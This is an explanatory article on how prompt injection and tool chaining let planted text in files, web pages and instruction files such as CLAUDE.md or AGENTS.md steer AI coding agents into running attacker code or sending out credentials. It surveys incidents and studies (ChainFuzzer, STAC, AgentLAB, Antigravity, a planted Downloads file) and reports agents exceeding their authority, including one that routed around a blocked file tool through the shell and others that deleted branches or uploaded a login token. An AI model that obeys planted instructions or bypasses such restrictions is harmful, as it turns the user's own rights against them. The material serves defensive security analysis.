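# How attackers chain file-reading and code-execution tools in AI agents, and how tool removal and human approval break the chain

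## How an AI agent reads files and runs code

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The model acts through tools, which are software that the surrounding program can run on request. A file reader returns the contents of files to the model. A code executor runs code or shell commands (text commands normally typed into a terminal) that the model has chosen. Coding agents, which write and repair software, need both tools because they have to read the existing code and then run it to find out whether a change worked.

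The main example here is Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It runs in a terminal or code editor on the user's computer, and Anthropic documents its permission system in enough detail to follow each step.

### The loop on one small task

Anthropic gives developers who build on Claude Code a worked example using the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains source code, and a test is a short program that checks whether other code works correctly.

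The harness, the program around the model, first sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model can only produce text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with particular arguments. The harness then runs the tool.

In the first turn, the model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns output showing three failures. In the second turn, the model calls the file reader on auth.ts and its test file, and the harness returns the text of both. In the third turn, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of `npm test`, and this time every test passes. The fourth turn is a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that turn contains no tool call.

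The user typed one line and did not need to do anything else. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls in the same way, each depending on the result of the last.

All of this text collects in the context window, which holds all the text the model can use to produce its next output. The window does not reset between turns, so by the time the model requests its edit, the window holds the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's one line, the test output and two whole files. The edit depends on all of this text, though most of it did not come from the user. This makes the agent useful, because nobody had to tell it where the bug was. When the window fills up in long sessions, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests, but Anthropic warns that it may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

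### The agent has the user's rights

When the harness starts a command on the user's computer, the operating system runs it under the user's account and does not distinguish commands a model chose from commands the user chose. Unless someone has set up extra limits, the command can do whatever the user could do. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command the user could, including build tools, version control, system utilities and scripts.

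NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's AI Red Team, lists what an attacker would look for on a developer's machine: private source code, keys that open other computers, and files of access tokens, which are often inside the project folder itself. Write access matters as much as read access, because some files in a user's home folder run automatically whenever a terminal opens. A command that changes one of them can cause other code to run later, after the agent has finished.

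In Claude Code's Manual mode, where a person reviews the agent's actions, the file tools need the user's approval to read or write outside the folder in which the user started Claude Code. But this limit is only an approval prompt, and according to Anthropic, a shell command, once approved, can still write anywhere the user's account can.

The text of a command also may not show what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration and test files contain, including anything the agent has just written there. NVIDIA notes that a harness can inspect a tool call and its arguments before the command runs, but cannot track what happens once the command starts its own process.

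An agent inherits the user's rights when it works directly on the user's machine. Each cloud session that Anthropic hosts instead gets an isolated virtual machine with limited network access, and the user's GitHub credentials stay outside it.

### Why a model can follow instructions in a file

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a file all reach the model in that one sequence. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

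*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may treat that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system.

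People who know web security tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a cure. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, and the database never interprets the input as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

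As partial remedies, developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, mark off outside text (with tags, for instance), or run a detector over incoming content. David C accepts that such measures can make injection harder, but describes them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He is most sceptical of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction.

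This argument is based on how models work, not on a measured failure rate. It would hold even if a well-trained model ignored nearly all planted instructions, because there would still be no guarantee like the one a parameterised query provides. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. An agent that can read files and inherits its user's rights fits this description closely, because whoever wrote a file may have no account on the user's computer, while the agent that reads it has the user's account. David C concludes that designers should assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access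 to the agent's tools, and should limit what those tools can do with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgment.

### Three origins of a harmful call

A harmful tool call can begin with a malicious user, with a third party who planted text, or with the agent itself.

A malicious user types the hostile instruction directly into the conversation. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that it is in debugging mode and should reveal its hidden rules. This is a serious problem for a company whose chatbot serves strangers, but it matters much less for a coding agent on the user's own laptop, where the user could run the same command without the agent.

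A third party cannot type into the conversation, and instead writes something where an agent is likely to read it. NVIDIA calls this the primary threat to coding agents. The places it names are ones that a programmer visits all day:

- code repositories, and the recorded history of changes inside them
- pull requests, which are changes that someone proposes to a project
- replies from outside services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents extra tools
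- instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which a project can carry with it

Claude Code loads an instruction file, CLAUDE.md, in every session to give the model the project's rules and conventions. A repository downloaded from a stranger can also contain this file, which puts the stranger's text where the model normally receives legitimate instructions.

The agent can also cause harm with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of such incidents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent understood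 the goal but took steps toward it that the user had not authorized. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, such as believing that a shared resource exists only for testing. It also lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, as a possible cause, but said when it introduced auto mode that it was not seeing this in practice.

Anthropic notes that blocking a harmful call stops the harm whatever caused it. But a failure rate that would be tolerable for accidents may be far too high for attacks, because a third party can study the defences, try different wordings until one works, and then leave that wording where many agents will read it. What follows deals mainly with third-party attacks, and covers accidents where the same defence has to handle both.

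### Which calls wait for a person

Designers tend to sort tools by what they can do to the machine. Reading a file doesn't change it, but a shell command can delete it, send it somewhere or install a new program. Claude Code follows this division. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, shell commands and file edits need approval, while file reads and text searches don't. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists only reads as running without approval in Manual mode. Claude Code also treats some shell commands as reads, including the usual ones for listing a folder, printing a file and searching for a phrase.

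The division is also convenient. Even the small task above involved two file reads, and an agent that asked before each one would be tiresome to use on a large project.

Anthropic treats some file reads as risky. Claude Code asks before reading files outside the starting folder. It also asks before its file tools read from a network path, because on Windows just looking up such a path can send the user's credentials to another computer. These checks cover what a read does to the machine or gives away. They don't cover how the text of an ordinary project file may affect the model's next request, which is the source of the two tools' combined risk.

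When a call needs approval, the harness holds it and shows the user a prompt. Anthropic's prompt for the test command in the example contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can answer yes, answer no, switch to auto mode, or answer yes and ask not to see the question again for commands that begin with `npm test`. If the user says no and types a reason, the model receives the reason and takes it into account as it continues the task.

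When a user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code creates an allow-rule, which lets a class of tool calls run without an approval prompt. For a shell command, it saves the rule and applies it in later sessions in the same repository. Users can also write rules that always ask or always refuse, and a refusal overrides any allow-rule that matches the same call. The harness enforces all these rules independently of the model, so instructions in a file may change what the model requests but not which requests the rules allow.

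In current versions, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default, so most people no longer begin in manual mode. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions in place of the user.

A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system, that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Approval controls whether a command starts, while the sandbox limits what the command and any processes it starts can do once they are running. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and if it cannot start, for example because a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the file reader works outside it, under the permission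 rules.

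## How reading a file can lead to running an attacker's code

A file reader cannot run anything, and a code executor runs only the commands the model generates. In an agent that has both, text from a file stays in the context window while the model generates its next command, so whoever wrote the file can influence that command. A graph of the tools can be used to check the whole set for this problem.

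### The tool graph

Each tool is a point in the graph. An arrow runs from tool A to tool B if A's output, or something A has stored, can influence the arguments of a later call to B. A source is a tool through which untrusted content enters the agent, and untrusted content is any text that someone other than the user or operator could have written. A sink is a tool whose call can do serious harm if an attacker influences its arguments. A tool chain is dangerous when it forms a path from a source to a sink:

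$$t_1 \to t_2 \to \cdots \to t_n, \qquad t_1 \in S, \quad t_n \in K, \quad n \ge 2$$

Here $S$ is the set of sources, $K$ is the set of sinks, and $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tools in the order the agent calls them. The same tool may appear more than once.

"Influence" includes both copying, as when a model takes a web address from a search result and puts it in a download request, and less direct effects, as when a model reads a paragraph and then chooses a command that shares no words with it. Both count because the model may draw on anything in its context window when it writes an argument. In principle, then, any tool that returns text has an arrow to any tool that accepts free text, and the graph of a typical coding agent has nearly every possible arrow. An arrow means only that influence is possible, not that a particular model is likely to follow a particular planted instruction.

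*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches agents for dangerous chains of tools and is more selective about which tools it connects. It connects two tools when a field that the first returns, such as a file path, fits a parameter of the second, or when the first can store content that the second can later read or execute. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would produce, such as a document summariser feeding a tool that builds a database index. This keeps the number of chains small enough to test, but the filter could also discard a dangerous chain, since an attacker may want the agent to do something that the task never called for.

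Under their rule, a tool counts as a sink only if its inputs can reach a dangerous operation inside it, such as running a command or querying a database, so a tool that always runs one fixed command does not count. This exclusion can miss dangerous tools in coding agents, because a fixed command such as `npm test` still runs code from the project's files. The graph includes such cases only if the contents of any file a call loads count as part of the call's arguments.

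### Passing text directly or through storage

In direct passing, the model uses one tool's output in its next call, such as by giving the download tool an address from a search. In stored passing, one tool saves data that another reads later. Wu and colleagues list files, database records, search indexes and caches as common places to store this data. In their example, an agent downloads content, writes it to a file and then runs the file.

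With direct passing, the command's origin is still in the context window, so anyone who reads the full session record can find it. With stored passing, the last call may contain only a file name, so a person who sees only that call can't tell who wrote the file's contents.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that reaches an agent through a database. The malicious document looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained an instruction to list the computer's environment variables (settings that programs receive from the operating system, often including access keys) and post some of them to a Slack channel. In the scenario, a user downloads the document with others and loads them all into a searchable database. When the user asked about the document's subject, Claude Opus 4 retrieved the document and used a terminal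 tool to carry out the instruction.

The user's request in this demonstration also told Claude to perform any actions that the search returned. The experiment therefore shows that text in a document can become a command, but it is weak evidence about how readily a model obeys a planted instruction without that permission from the user. Kong and colleagues report no success rate for the demonstration.

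### Planted instructions that end as a command

Text in a file can become a command in five steps.

1. **The attacker writes the text.** The attacker must control some text that the agent might read, such as a file in a public repository or a comment on a proposed change. The user sees a normal project.
2. **The agent reads it.** The attacker needs the user's task to lead the agent to that text, but does not need an account on the user's machine. The user may see a line reporting that the agent read a file. In Claude Code, a read inside the working folder brings up no approval prompt.
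3. **The model treats the text as an instruction.** The attacker controls the wording and nothing else, so the attack can fail here. The user sees nothing of this step unless the model mentions the instruction.
4. **The model requests a command.** The attacker now has influence over the executor's arguments. If the harness asks for approval, the user sees the command, but the prompt in Anthropic's example does not show which file led the model to it. If an allow-rule covers the command, the user gets no prompt.
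5. **The command runs with the user's rights.** The attacker needs nothing further. The user sees the command's output, which may look ordinary.

The attacker does only the first step, and the agent does the rest while working on the user's task. The attack can do harm without stealing anything, because a command can delete the project even on a machine with no secrets or network connection.

### Secrets that leave through the executor

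An attacker can also use the file reader to obtain credentials. Once the agent reads a file of access tokens or passwords, they are in its context window, and the executor can send them to another computer. The executor can also use them directly, for example to log in to a server, which gives the attacker access to machines the agent could not reach before.

Here the executor receives a secret from the user's own file and an instruction to send or use it, which usually comes from untrusted content that the agent read somewhere else. The attacker must control that content and, for theft, must also have somewhere to receive the data, but doesn't need to control the file that holds the secret or even know what is in it. Sometimes no attacker is involved. The agent in Anthropic's incident log that uploaded an engineer's login token did so out of overeagerness.

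The security company PromptArmor demonstrated a theft of code and credentials in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. The software developer Simon Willison described the case in November 2025 in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The attacker disguised a web page as a guide to connecting with a business software product and included instructions in print too small for a person to notice. The instructions presented the theft as a step toward drawing a picture of the user's code. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini model, collected pieces of code and the user's cloud credentials, then used its browser tool to open an address that contained them.

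A user watching this would have seen an agent consult a guide, look through the project and open a web page. Antigravity restricted which sites the browser tool could visit, but the default list of allowed sites included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests. According to Willison, Google already listed data theft and code execution through planted instructions as known issues that it was working to fix.

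### Four tools and four routes

Suppose an agent has tools to fetch a web page, read a file, write a file and run code. The user asks it to upgrade a library (a package of code that other people maintain) and get the project working again. The agent fetches the library's upgrade guide and reads the files that came with the library. Strangers wrote both, so the page fetcher and the file reader are sources. The tool that runs code is the sink. If the file writer can write only inside the project, it is a carrier between the sources and the sink.

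Untrusted content has two ways in. From either one, it can reach the executor directly or through a written file, which gives four routes.

| Route | What the agent does | What someone judging each call sees |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Page → run | Finds a planted setup step in the guide and requests it as a command | A documentation page, then a setup command |
| File → run | Finds a planted setup step in the library's notes and requests it as a command | A file read, then a setup command |
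| Page → write → run | Copies sample code from the guide into the project, then runs the tests | A documentation page, a small edit, then the usual tests |
| File → write → run | Copies a sample settings file from the library into the project, then runs the tests | A file read, a small edit, then the usual tests |

The agent could also follow a longer path, such as saving a page to a file, reading the file back and then running a command from it. Such paths still start at one of the two sources and end at the executor. Removing the file writer would leave only the two direct routes, provided the executor could not write files itself.

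Every call in the table is reasonable for the job. Similarly, Wu and colleagues observe that a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug would expect it to search for a patch, download it, save it and run it.

Permission systems commonly judge tools or calls one at a time, as Claude Code's does. According to Anthropic, if a user chooses not to be prompted again about file edits, that choice lasts until the session ends. An example configuration in Docker's documentation for its own agents approves every tool whose name begins with "read", along with shell commands that list a folder or print a file. Each of these settings is sensible for the tool it covers, but none of them covers the dangerous sequence of calls, in which reading a file leads to running an attacker's code.

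Two runs of the example show why this fails. The project contains only code that the user trusts in the first run, but in the second the agent has just copied an attacker's code into it. Both runs end with exactly the same call, `npm test`, so a rule that checks only the call must either block ordinary testing or allow the attack. A person whose approval prompt shows only the command has the same two options.

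On the direct routes, a person has a better chance of catching the attack, because the approval prompt shows the planted command, which may look wrong. But documentation is full of unfamiliar setup commands, and the prompt doesn't show who suggested this one. Refusing it would still break the chain, but the user would be refusing because the command looked odd, without any evidence that it came from a stranger's text.

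Li, He and colleagues (2025) found in *STAC* that the same weakness exists when the attacker is the user. Access controls that check one call at a time can allow every step of a sequence that is harmful as a whole. To cover the four routes, a check must account for where a command and the files behind it came from. Wu and colleagues propose labelling values that come from untrusted content and rejecting dangerous calls that contain them.

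### An executor that reads files itself

An agent whose only tool is a shell still has a complete dangerous chain, because a shell can both read files and run code. When a shell command prints a file, the output goes back to the model just as a file reader's would, and that output can influence the next command. The shell is therefore both a source and a sink, and in the graph it has an arrow to itself.

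This happened in the Antigravity case. By default, Google blocks Antigravity's file tools from opening files that a project has marked to be kept out of version control, including the file with the cloud credentials. The model's recorded reasoning shows that it tried the file tools, was blocked, and then used a shell command. The restriction did not cover the shell, so the command returned the file's contents.

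In another example, from UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions, a rule that keeps Claude Code's file reader away from a user's keys does not stop a shell command from printing them. A University of Vermont guide warns that restricting access to a file through one tool does not automatically restrict it through the other, so an administrator has to restrict each separately.

What each tool can do therefore matters more than how many tools an agent has. A general-purpose shell can read, write, fetch and run, so it could do the work of all four tools in the example.

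### A user who asks the agent to run a downloaded script

Suppose a user finds an installation script on a website and tells the agent to download and run it. This path fits the definition because the script is untrusted content and reaches the executor through a written file. But the model is following the user's instruction and has not been tricked, and the user could have run the same script without an agent.

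The definition should still include this case, because a malicious script does the same damage whoever authorised it. A dangerous chain requires only that untrusted content can reach a sink. The model does not have to follow planted text as if it came from the user, as it does in prompt injection. A defence that makes models better at ignoring planted instructions would therefore not protect this user.

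Small changes to the request change how much the user has authorised. A user who asks the agent to "find a patch" has agreed to run some patch, but the agent chooses which one, and an attacker can try to get it to choose theirs. If the user instead names a script, they haven't agreed to any instructions in the script's output, so a model that follows those instructions has again fallen for prompt injection.

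In August 2026 Willison described a harder version. A third-party package's instructions for running its tests begin with a command that uses a second package to download needed files. The second package is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. The instructions look like those of any legitimate project, and a careful programmer might follow them. Willison was not sure that any automated review of the agent's actions could protect against this. The model would have made no obvious mistake, since the user wanted it to follow the project's test instructions.

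### A chain across two sessions

On Monday, a user asks an agent to research a library and save notes in the project. The agent fetches a page containing a setup step planted by an attacker. It copies the step into its notes but runs no commands. On Thursday, the user opens a new session and asks the agent to get the project running. The agent reads the notes and runs the setup step.

Neither session looks dangerous by itself, because Monday's runs no command and Thursday's reads only a local file that the agent wrote, not a web page. The path goes from fetching to writing to reading to running, and the arrow from the file writer to the file reader crosses from one session to the next. The definition covers this path as long as "something A has stored" has no time limit. The notes must also count as untrusted content, even though the agent saved them, because a stranger supplied part of their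 text.

Some agents also have a memory that works similarly. According to Kong and colleagues, the agent writes a record, later retrieves records that resemble the current request, and then uses them. They review attacks that put harmful text into the memory through ordinary conversation, where another user's harmless request can later retrieve it. If an agent copied planted text into Claude Code's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, that text would likewise reach the model in every later session without anyone asking for the file. If the user had also created an allow-rule for the command in an earlier session, the command would run without an approval prompt.

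### The lethal trifecta

The best-known warning about combining tools, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), concerns data theft. It explains that an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it away. Willison advises users to avoid this combination entirely, since nobody knows how to reliably stop models from following planted instructions.

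A single tool can have all three properties. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issue reports written by anyone, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. A code executor has two of the properties, because it can open private files with the user's rights and can contact other computers unless a sandbox prevents it. Adding any source of untrusted content supplies the third.

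In the tool graph, the trifecta corresponds to secrets leaving through a sink. The trifecta also covers agents that run no code, such as an email assistant that reads messages from strangers and can forward the user's mail. But it leaves out much of the damage planted instructions can do through an executor. A command that wipes a project needs no private data or outside contact, so removing the agent's means of communication would prevent the theft of secrets but not the deletion of the project.

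Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomed a broader rule from Meta. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three without starting a new session should be supervised, for example through human approval.

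The rule covers more than theft, because changing state includes deleting a file. But in a paragraph he soon added to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labels the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as safe, even though this combination can do harm without any private data. On the tool graph, it is already a source with a path to a sink.

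Another weakness is that the rule covers only one session at a time. The agent in the Monday and Thursday example could satisfy it on both days. On Monday it reads a stranger's page and changes a file but has no sensitive access. On Thursday it has sensitive access and can run commands, but it reads only the project's own notes. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security commentary published the day after Meta's rule, mbgsec asks whether changing state includes the agent's own internal state, and calls this crucial for agents that keep a lasting scratch pad. Counting the notes as untrustworthy input on Thursday would close the gap, but someone would have to track where they came from.

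### The confused deputy

David C's comparison of a language model to a confused deputy goes back to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could store usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

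The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from both the customer and the system and could not specify which it was using for a given action.

In Hardy's example, the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler permission to write in the system folder. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, adding a code executor to an agent doesn't change the file reader, but any file it can open could now contain commands that the agent runs.

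At Tymshare, the customer put a file name where the compiler expected one, and the compiler followed its fixed code. With a coding agent, text in a file can change which action the model chooses. The Tymshare attacker was also the customer running the compiler, whereas the person running a coding agent is usually the victim.

Tymshare's first fix for the confused deputy problem was to let programs declare which authority they were using for each request. An agent could do this only if its model could reliably distinguish commands prompted by the user from commands prompted by a file. A model that mistook a planted instruction for the user's would declare the wrong authority. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported David C's warning about prompt injection with the remark that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models.

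Hardy preferred a different remedy, the capability, which is a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would have held one for the statistics file, and the customer would have given it another for the debugging output. A file name typed by the customer would not have opened any file. Capabilities can't stop a model from being misled, but they can limit what it can misuse. A tool that runs one project's tests and can access only that project is close to this idea. A general shell, by contrast, accepts any file name the model writes and opens any file the user may open.

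## How often tool chains can be exploited

An arrow in the tool graph means that text could influence a command, but doesn't show how often this happens. Published figures range from zero to more than 95%, largely because researchers measured different things. Some counted weaknesses in agents' tools, while others measured how often a hostile user could persuade a model to make a harmful sequence of calls, or how often planted text led to a harmful action.

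### Weaknesses in 20 open-source agents

In March 2026, Wu and colleagues published results from running ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source agent applications, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangChain. The applications had 998 tools in total, and each had at least 2,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity.

ChainFuzzer searches backwards from the sinks, so it doesn't have to try most combinations of tools. A scan of the tools' source code found 199 sinks. ChainFuzzer then looked for tools that could feed each one, which produced 2,388 candidate chains. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found 183 correct at every step.

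An agent may still never follow a candidate chain. ChainFuzzer therefore generates a user request for each chain that should make the agent call those tools in that order, runs the agent, and rewrites the request wherever the agent strayed from the chain. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row, and it found such a request for 2,213 of the chains. It then places hostile input in the request or in content that a tool will fetch, and checks whether that input reaches the dangerous operation inside the sink.

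Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to confirm 365 separate vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 applications. Of these, 302 required more than one tool to exploit. Without the step that links tools together, ChainFuzzer found only 63 vulnerabilities.

| Where the chain ends | Input from the user | Input from the environment | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Shell command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
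| Network request | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Database query | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Text template | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 225 | 140 | 365 |

"Environment" here covers web pages, files, database records and anything else a tool brings in. The 39 and the 26 matter most to someone running a coding agent on a laptop. In these 65 cases, fewer than one in five of the total, content from the environment ended up as a command or as running code. Some of the 65 may involve only one tool, because Wu and colleagues report the split by origin separately from the split by number of tools.

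These figures count weaknesses and don't measure how often attacks succeed. ChainFuzzer had a large advantage because it chose the user's request, whereas an attacker who plants text in a file has to work with whatever the user asks. In a sample of 200 chains, ChainFuzzer's first requests listed the steps in order, yet the agent completed the chain in only 27% of runs. After ChainFuzzer rewrote the requests, the agent completed the chain in 95% of runs. An agent in everyday use would therefore probably fail to complete many of these chains.

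ChainFuzzer also had access to the tools' source code, but so does an attacker targeting open-source agents. Wu and colleagues tested the agents only with GPT-5.1, and they note that a blocked network connection or a missing password can stop a chain that works elsewhere. The count is too low in one respect, because their rule for sinks excludes tools that run a fixed command such as `npm test`.

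The model's own safeguards gave some protection. Wu and colleagues took 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities and tried each one five times with the same plain hostile input. This worked in 18% of trials overall and in 10% of trials on vulnerabilities that ended in a shell command. When ChainFuzzer varied the input, the overall figure rose to 89%. Since every vulnerability in the sample had already worked at least once, 89% measures how repeatable they are, and a new attack on an unknown agent would presumably succeed less often. But ChainFuzzer found vulnerabilities quickly, taking about 20 minutes per application on average to find the first.

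### Attackers who talk to the agent

In Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC), the attacker is the user and can send the agent follow-up requests. In an example from Li and colleagues, the attacker first asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the compressed copy has everything, and finally to delete all compressed files because the disk is nearly full. Each request sounds like routine housekeeping, but together they delete both the original and the compressed copy.

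Li and colleagues used language models to produce 483 cases like this. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful. Another runs the calls in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office workspace, and repairs any that fail. A third writes the user messages that would lead to the early calls. The tested agent receives these early messages and calls as conversation history, and an attacking model then has up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call.

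Li and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-4.1, its smaller version, and six open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, which anyone can download. On average, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one turn and 91.2% after three. Only Magistral-Small stayed below 90%, at 77.8%, which they attribute to the model sometimes being unable to carry out the task. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked. Li and colleagues leave checks by people and other models to later work.

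The chain accounted for only part of this success. On 390 of the cases, a single message asking for the same harmful result, with no prior conversation, worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack.

Attacks also succeeded much less often with real tools. Li and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to a working file server and browser, and let the attacker see only the tool descriptions. Over 32 matched tasks, attacks with a prepared chain succeeded 35.5% of the time and improvised ones 12.5%. They regard these results as closer to what an outside attacker could achieve, but the sample is small.

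All the defences tested were text added to the agent's standing instructions, and none removed a tool or required a person to approve a call. With no defence, the attack on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 87.4% of cases at the first turn. The best defence at that stage, an instruction to weigh harms against benefits before every tool call, cut this to 58.6%. By the third turn, the attacking model had adapted and was succeeding against it in 86.7% of cases. A list of safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments held up better, but still let through 78.1% of attacks at the end.

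In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of attack on some newer models. AgentLAB is a set of 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, and tool chaining is one of its five attack types. The tool-chaining attacks follow the STAC method, but the attacking program gets up to 20 turns and automatically rewrites messages that aren't working. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that succeeded with no defence and with each of two defences. Self-Reminder adds safety reminders to the standing instructions, and Llama-Guard is a separate model that tries to spot hostile messages.

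| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Llama-Guard |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen-3 | 96.3 | 81.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9 | 61.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6 | 75.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 66.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.3 | 57.9 | 46.7 |

GPT-5.1 did no better than the much older GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but tool chaining still worked on it far more often than attempts to talk it into the whole harmful task, which succeeded 27.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues think its safeguards catch a harmful request more readily than a series of harmless-looking ones. On every model, the separate model stopped more attacks than the reminders did, but it still let through roughly half or more.

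In both studies, the attacker types into the conversation, reads the replies and tries again. Someone who plants text in a repository has to write it in advance and usually can't see how the agent responds, so the success rates of over 90% are poor estimates of how often a poisoned file would work.

AgentLAB also compares two attacks in which the attacker controls only what the tools return. A standard planted message with fixed wording succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2.08% of cases. When the attacking program could spread the instructions over several tool results and revise them after a failure, the rate rose to 21.5%. Neither attack succeeded against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The program could see the agent's tool calls and intermediate reasoning, which is more than a stranger could see on a victim's machine. But an attacker can practise on their own copy of a widely sold agent, then plant the version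 that worked.

### A demonstration with a clean repository

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a proof-of-concept attack on Claude Code by researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN). eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) dates the attack to June 25, 2026. The attack used a repository that contained no malicious code. The agent followed its normal-looking setup instructions, which led it to fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. This gave the attacker a live connection to the machine with the developer's permissions.

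The harmful code arrived only while the setup was running, so neither a person nor a scanner would have found it in the repository, and there was no suspicious text for the model to detect. Willison worried about a similar case, in which a project's test instructions bring in a malicious package.

Researchers ran the demonstration as an experiment, with no victim. It shows that the whole chain can run on a current coding agent, but one working example isn't enough to estimate a success rate. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will actually execute, and that developers treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code.

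### A planted file on a customer's computer

At least one attempt has turned up outside the laboratory. In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, reported finding a hostile instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It was named AGENTS.md, which Codex treats much as Claude Code treats CLAUDE.md, and it looked like engineering guidelines. It was meant to make the agent install a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code.

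Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Forever stopped the customer's agent mid-session, as it tried to install the package. If so, the agent had already turned the planted text into a command, and it took separate software to keep that command from doing harm.

Nobody knows how the file got there. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* explains that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a compromised website, because a site can put a file in the Downloads folder without the user's consent. Many people seem to be exposed to this. Clubic reports that, according to Forever's records, half of the company's customers start an agent in that folder at least occasionally, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their machines.

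The account of the incident comes from Forever, whose business is protecting against such attacks. Even if the account is accurate, it describes one blocked attempt and can't show how common such attempts are. Users without monitoring software might never find out that a file had misled their agent.

Forever tested the attack in its own laboratory, separately from the incident. Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts when the file was in a Downloads folder that Codex already trusted. Most of these runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file also made Codex change settings for the whole computer, so that later sessions in any project would run the attacker's command.

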